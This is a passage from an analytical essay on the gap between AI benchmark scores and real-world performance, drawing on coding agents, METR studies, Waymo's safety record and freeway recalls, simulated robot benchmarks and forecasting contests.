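For a forecast, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. If agents' horizon on real work is always a sixteenth of their horizon on benchmarks, success on real work follows the same curve as the benchmark scores, four doublings later. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a delay of 14 months. Even Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 would delay the curve by only 18 or 19 months. A company whose agents fell short of its expectations this year would see those expectations met sometime in 2028.

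A growing gap means that the horizon on real work doubles more slowly than the horizon on benchmarks. The curve is then stretched as well as late, and the delay gets longer for longer tasks. Starting from the October figures above, the dates at which OpenAI's agents would handle tasks of a full working week (40 hours) are:

| Success on 40-hour tasks | If horizons double every 3.6 months | If they keep growing as from March to October |
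|---|---|---|
| 50% | January 2028 | July 2028 |
| 80% | December 2028 | about 2037 |

The lower right-hand figure is the least reliable in the table, though it makes Naam's argument look very strong. It assumes that the 80% horizon grew 1.3-fold in seven months, but an error of one percentage point in each October rate would be enough to change that to a doubling or a decline.

The 50% horizon is a steadier measure. OpenAI's grew 2.6-fold from March to October, while METR's central trend implies 3.9-fold growth, so on that trend the gap widened from about 11-fold to 16-fold. But METR's interval for the doubling time extends to 4.9 months, and at that rate its horizon would have grown 2.7-fold, almost the same as OpenAI's. The data are therefore compatible with the gap growing by half or not at all. Naam's comparison of June with October is even more sensitive to noise because it covers only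 four months.

OpenAI's success rates would also be hard to compare over time even with more months of data, because its researchers choose new tasks every day, whereas METR gives every model the same ones. As agents improve, people tend to trust them with harder work, and OpenAI found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person corrects for the extra length, but two three-hour tasks can still differ a lot in how messy they are. Agents have improved faster than the success rates show if messy tasks have become more common, and more slowly if researchers have learned to avoid what agents are bad at.

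OpenAI could separate these effects by saving a sample of real requests from March, along with the code and files as they were then, and giving them to each new model. The sample would become a benchmark and eventually go out of date, but for a year or two it would show whether performance on real work lags behind test scores by a fixed amount or by more each month.

### Patches that pass the tests and still get rejected

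Part of the gap comes from what counts as success. SWE-bench accepts a patch if the project's tests pass. Maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and avoids unrelated changes, and tests can't easily check documentation or general quality.

In March 2026, METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by AI agents as if deciding whether to accept them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Because reviewers can be fussy or inconsistent, METR also showed them human patches that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of those, and METR adjusted the estimate of about half for this.

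The same share probably doesn't hold for the top SWE-bench Verified score of 95.5%, because the agents in the study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and newer ones may write tidier code. If it did hold, fewer than half of the problems would end in a patch that a maintainer would accept. The study's agents also had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise the patch after a reviewer's comments. Many of the rejected patches might have needed only an hour's more work.

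The study also offers some evidence that the gap is growing. Successive agents seemed to improve more slowly in the maintainers' judgment than on the benchmark, though the evidence for this was weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. We would expect this if developers train models to pass tests and give less attention to what reviewers want. Companies can fix this fairly easily by collecting reviewers' decisions and training on those too.

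### Does AI make programmers faster?

Even an acceptable patch may not save time if writing instructions and checking the result take longer than doing the work yourself. In early 2025, METR tested whether AI saved programmers time. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

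The 19% slowdown is out of date, though people still quote it as if it described today's tools. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, says that newer models materially speed developers up. In the raw data of the follow-up trial, programmers from the first trial finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in about 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

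METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than it measured, because some programmers refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the trial. They expected AI to help and didn't want to risk having to work without it. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a programmer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the programmer withholds the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show no effect.

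Many programmers had also started running several agents at once, and timing each task separately then gives the wrong measure of their productivity. Suppose someone normally does four one-hour tasks in a row. With four agents working in parallel, each task might take two hours, but all four would be done after two hours instead of four. The programmer's output per hour would double, even though each task took twice as long with AI.

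For these reasons METR is changing the design and exploring other methods, such as automated analysis of coding transcripts. Its later estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before avoids the problem of withheld tasks, because it is based on the output of a whole company. But the estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and it does not show how much of the change AI caused.

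The older trial shows that surveys can mislead. Programmers who were slower with AI thought they were faster, so the OpenAI researchers who would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep their agents could also be wrong about how much the agents help. But they would have to be wrong by a lot, and they have had much more practice with much better tools.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

These averages would not have led anyone to expect the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) how Claude translated about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. A programmer translating 500 lines a day would need more than four years. By that estimate, the job was more than 30,000 times as long as a task that agents inside OpenAI finish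 80% of the time.

The time horizon applies to one unassisted attempt at a whole task, which is very different from how Bun was rewritten. An engineer can divide a translation into thousands of small pieces, run many agents at once, and send back the pieces that fail. An 80% success rate on each piece is then adequate if the failures are detected. A short horizon therefore affects how much supervision agents need, but it doesn't limit the size of the project that people can complete with them.

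Bun is a favourable case. Anthropic owns it and had good reason to publicize a success, and people rarely write about rewrites they abandoned. More importantly, the old program already did what the new one was supposed to do, so the agents could compare the two whenever they were unsure. MirrorCode's tasks have the same advantage. OpenAI's researchers usually don't have a finished version of the code they are asking for, which is probably a large part of why agents can translate half a million lines of Bun and still fail three times out of four at writing code to serve a model.

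## Driverless cars, robots and forecasting contests

OpenAI's figures on delegated work cover less than a year, but driverless cars have decades of history, long enough to see what comes between a good score and a working service. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, crossed the United States in a minivan whose computer did 98.2% of the steering, while they worked the brakes and accelerator themselves. After that near-perfect steering score, it took another 25 years before members of the public could hail a car with nobody at the wheel.

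### Waymo's service

Waymo, the company that offered those rides, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. In 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone in one of its cars in Austin. Waymo did not start even a limited service there until 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Waymo had started service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

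For a while, the number of Waymo rides grew as fast as any benchmark score. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, a doubling about every five months. eWeek calculated that at that rate Waymo would probably reach a million a week by early 2026. Growth slowed instead, and *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports a little over half a million a week in November 2026, when the earlier trend would have given about 3.5 million.

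The cars' safety record doesn't explain the slowdown. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and compares its injury crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
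| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |

Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have been in about 1,020. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the numbers are about 3 for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers.

As with other human baselines, the result depends a lot on how one estimates the human rate. Drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figures also vary between cities, mostly because the human rates do.

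The IIHS study is an independent check, though on less driving. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, it found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, but it is based on only 64 driverless crashes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also points out that driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to get hurt. That can't explain much of the difference, because Waymo's cars were also in 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and airbags can go off in a car with no passengers.

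Waymo may also be getting close to the ceiling on some of these measures, because even a perfect driver can't always avoid being hit from behind. Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and its count includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

### What happened on the freeways

All of those comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo has had problems with construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the American road safety regulator, describes how six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added precautions. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had either not recognized the construction zone or put too much weight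 on avoiding other hazards.

Waymo stopped its freeway rides, wrote new software, and installed it in every driverless car by June 29. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them on November 11. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It then paused driverless freeway rides in every city.

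Two Waymo recalls followed within days, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning traffic directed by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). They covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless cars, which did not reliably stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

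These failures are rare. Waymo said in May that its cars safely passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (SFist, 2026). The 13 cars in the filing went wrong over 38 days, which is about one failure in 29,000 passages. The true failure rate on freeways must be much higher, since many of those passages were presumably on ordinary streets and the filing mentions other events without counting them. Still, the cars could easily have scored perfectly on a test of a few hundred construction zones.

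The failures also came in groups, with five cars on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. All the cars run much the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next to arrive probably will too. Human drivers make more mistakes, but they don't all make the same one at the same time. Regulators have good reason to care about this clustering, which a crash rate averaged over millions of miles hides.

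### Why the last part takes so long

Rare situations slow progress near the end of the curve because engineers often can't fix a problem until the cars have encountered it. Suppose one kind of hazard turns up every 1,000 miles, another every 10,000, another every 100,000, and so on, and engineers fix each kind after a few encounters. Each tenfold reduction in failures then takes ten times as much driving as the one before.

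Failures fall even more slowly if the rare hazards are also more varied. With three times as many kinds of hazard at each step, ten times the driving reduces failures only 3.3-fold, and a tenfold reduction takes about 80 times the driving. Real hazards aren't this orderly, and simulation lets engineers practise on some that the cars have never met. Still, flooded roads were a second reason for Waymo to change its software in May, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Waymo pauses US freeway robo-taxis to update software*. Human drivers need no special training to be wary of a flood or a row of cones.

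A fixed test would miss most rare hazards. A benchmark of 1,000 five-mile drives has only a 5% chance of including a hazard that occurs once every 100,000 miles. A service that provides half a million rides of that length a week would meet the same hazard about 25 times a week. The benchmark could therefore saturate years before the service was ready, even if nobody cheated or chose unusually easy drives.

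Waymo has also avoided part of the problem by limiting where its cars drive. They are at Level 4 on the industry's scale, meaning they need no human supervision under certain conditions. IIHS notes that no car has reached Level 5, which would mean driving under all conditions. Remote staff help when a car gets stuck, and Waymo's June changes gave them a larger role in construction zones. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the result is "highly automated" but not autonomous.

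Reimer also warns that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of the 271 million miles behind the crash figures were driven by a system that no longer exists. The current system could be safer than the average over those miles, or it could have a new fault that hasn't shown up yet.

### Permits and cars

A driverless car that can do the job may still have to wait before it carries passengers. Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025, after its cars had driven themselves on freeways for years. When Waymo wanted to serve a larger area with a new vehicle, the motor vehicle department approved the change, and the California Public Utilities Commission then had to approve the updated plan for passenger safety. It did so in August 2026, in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The freeway ban will last until Waymo can show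 that its cars respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

Waymo also has to pay for more cars as it grows. Its 4,488 cars give half a million rides a week, or about 16 per car per day. In May, Waymo was planning for a million a week, which would take about twice as many cars unless each gave many more rides, along with more places to charge and clean them. An AI company also needs more hardware to double its users, but it can rent computers by the hour, and its customers already own phones and laptops.

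Permits and fleets account for only part of the delay in driverless cars, because the driving itself has also been slow to improve by METR's measure. Even for Tesla's system, which is installed in cars that customers buy, METR found that the time horizon was doubling only about every 20 months.

### Does deployment have its own speed limit?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI in general to face delays like Waymo's. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish four processes. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which sometimes happens only after firms, laws and social norms have changed. They argue that diffusion is slow wherever safety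 is critical.

Benchmarks mostly measure the first of these. So premise 5 could fail for many years even if a benchmark contained the right tasks, because a bank or hospital might need that long to reorganize its work. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan compares this delay to the electrification of factories and gives self-driving as an example of a second delay. On this view, AI systems have run out of internet text to learn from and must now learn by doing, which they can't do until people adopt them. Waymo, for example, had to put cars on the road and drive millions of miles to find rare situations.

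Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, argues that this is a reason for hope. If benefits and harms arise only when people deploy AI, there are many chances to shape them after a model exists, so the speed of laboratory progress matters less than people fear.

A lot of software, however, spreads in weeks. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users two months after its release in 2022. Between mid-August and October 2026, OpenAI's researchers nearly doubled the amount of work their coding agents did each day. Once a company has connected an AI system to its files, a better model reaches all its staff through an update, without any reorganization. Waymo's software also spread in weeks. Its June fix was in all its driverless cars 13 days after the first one got it, and the long waits were for permission to use it.

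Narayanan can answer that using a product is not the same as depending on it. According to the slides, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are from 2024, so they are probably too low now. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that benchmarks can miss usefulness, that reliability lags behind capability and that institutions change slowly, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's impact.

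Both sides have good examples, but the examples differ in whether a mistake can be undone. A researcher can throw away a bad patch, but a city can't undo a crash, so it wants evidence in advance, which takes time to collect. This does limit the speed of progress on work where mistakes are irreversible, but the timetable for driverless cars is a poor guide to spreadsheet work.

### Robots that master a simulated table

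Robots need to cope with the physical world too, but researchers usually test them in simulation, where a dropped cup costs nothing. Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, combined results from four simulated benchmarks of handling objects, with 212 test cases and 395,092 trials. They rated 44 policies, the programs that turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. On their scale,

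odds of success = policy's capability / task's difficulty

apart from an adjustment for policies that do unusually well or badly on one benchmark. To check the scale, they hid all of a policy's results on one benchmark and predicted them from its other results. The predicted average was off by 6.8 points, against 11.9 for simply guessing how other policies had done. Some ability is therefore shared across these benchmarks, as premise 3 requires.

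| Simulated benchmark | Released | Months until saturated |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | June 2023 | at most 12 |
| SimplerEnv, Google Robot tasks | May 2024 | 7 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX tasks | May 2024 | 21 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, fixed scenes | June 2025 | saturated at release |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomized scenes | June 2025 | 16 |
| RoboDojo | July 2026 | about 14 (forecast) |

The benchmarks that were hard at release therefore took 7 to 21 months to saturate, about as long as GPQA Diamond or less. But Yang and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best policy is expected to succeed at least half the time on 90% of its tasks, which is a much easier standard to meet than a near-perfect score. On RoboTwin's randomized scenes, the best average score was 76% when the benchmark counted as saturated.

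RoboDojo is the hardest of the four and includes tasks such as pouring balls into a vase and playing tic-tac-toe. In the four months after its release, the share of tasks on which the best policy should succeed at least half the time rose from 11% to 44%. The forecast that it will saturate around September 2027 assumes the pace since June 2026 continues. That pace is about ten times the pace before then and is estimated from five months of data.

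The forecast date may even be too late. The forecast leaves out Claude Fable 5.2, a general language model not trained to control robots, because there were no task-by-task results to fit. Anthropic reports that the model scored 65% on RoboDojo, compared with 42% for the best policy in the analysis.

Open-ended tasks were a bigger obstacle for these robots than long ones. Six of RoboDojo's eight long-horizon tasks were already below the best policy's ability level, while seven of the eight open-ended tasks were above it. Randomizing the robot's surroundings in RoboTwin also made the typical task about 11 times as difficult, enough to lower a 50% success rate to 8%. Policies would make up that loss in seven months at the recent pace of improvement, compared with six years at the pace before June 2026.

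### Robots in a factory and a home

Conditions in a real kitchen vary unpredictably from day to day, so simulated scores could overstate what a robot can do there. Scores fail to carry over even between simulations. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 97% of its trials on LIBERO but ranked 38th of the 44 policies overall. Yang and colleagues also cite tests on physical robots at more than a hundred sites, where the ranking of policies on one type of robot agreed only weakly with the ranking on another. They leave the question of whether progress in simulation carries over to real robots for later work.

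Some direct evidence comes from workplaces, though most of it is reported by the companies that make the robots. Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding. Its target was to place over 99% of parts correctly in every shift. The robots did one task in one place, with parts that always look the same. RoboDojo has 54 tasks, but a policy can count as having mastered one by succeeding half the time, so a robot could saturate that benchmark and still be too unreliable for BMW's line.

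In the same month another company, Physical Intelligence, reported that a robot had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and that a second robot had made espresso for 13 hours. The company achieved this by letting its model practise the tasks on real robots and learn from its mistakes and from people's corrections. Both cases show that robots can be reliable outside a simulation when somebody has prepared them for a particular job, but not how well a robot would do in a hundred homes it had never seen, with nobody from the company nearby.

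So for robots, premise 5 is mostly untested. Simulated scores are rising very quickly, but household robots have no public record comparable to Waymo's record of miles and injuries, which took about six years of public service to build.

### Questions nobody can have memorized

Forecasting contests avoid the contamination that makes scores on many other benchmarks hard to trust. Their questions are about future events, such as whether a law will pass next month, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. Each bot submits a probability, which is scored once the outcome is known.

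Like open mathematics problems, forecasting questions are protected only until their answers come out. Even a search limited to older pages may return one that somebody edited after that. Bots in a live contest can also copy any prediction market or crowd of human forecasters they can see. Copying would make a bot useful but wouldn't show that it could forecast on its own.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots. In spring 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. By spring 2026 the gap had almost closed. Ben Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026.

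The points are logarithmic. If the professionals give what actually happens a probability p, and the bots give it q, then

lead = 100 × ln(p / q)

A 20-point lead means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability 1.22 times as high as the bots did, such as 61% instead of 50%. A 0.26-point lead is the difference between 50.13% and 50%. The comparison stays fair as the questions change because both teams answer the same ones.

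*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took first and second place in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. It was the first win for an AI. One contest is weaker evidence than the team comparison, because winning against a large field usually takes some luck. Together, the two results leave little doubt that the best bots now forecast about as well as very good people on questions of this kind.

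A tie between bots and professionals doesn't show that a forecasting contest is saturated, because nobody knows the highest possible score. Some events are nearly unpredictable, while others only look that way. The bots may pull ahead next year, or both teams may already be near the limit of what anyone can predict.

### The price of being wrong once

Forecasting is a surprising success for premise 4, because it takes a long wait to establish whether a forecast was good. Yet the bots closed most of the gap in about a year, whereas driverless taxi rides did not go on sale until 2020, 25 years after a car steered itself for 98% of a trip. Slow checking is evidently less of an obstacle than it looks, because developers don't have to wait for each new question to resolve. They can practice on a large stock of old questions whose answers came out after a given model's training ended, and keep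 the live questions for the test.

Rare failures also matter less in forecasting than in driving. A forecaster's score is an average, so a hundred decent forecasts can make up for one bad miss. Pooling ten bots' estimates even cancels out errors. But California stopped Waymo's freeway rides over a handful of cars in the wrong lane, when the company's average performance was already excellent. Robots in simulation are judged on their average performance, but robots in a home full of children will be judged more on their rare failures, as driverless cars are.

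Even forecasting contests provide little evidence of how well forecasters predict rare disasters. It takes hundreds of questions to distinguish a forecaster who gives such events a 1% chance from one who correctly gives them 0.1%, and most contests have too few. An insurer who used the bots to estimate these risks would, like Waymo, have evidence of excellent average performance but little evidence about the cases that matter most.
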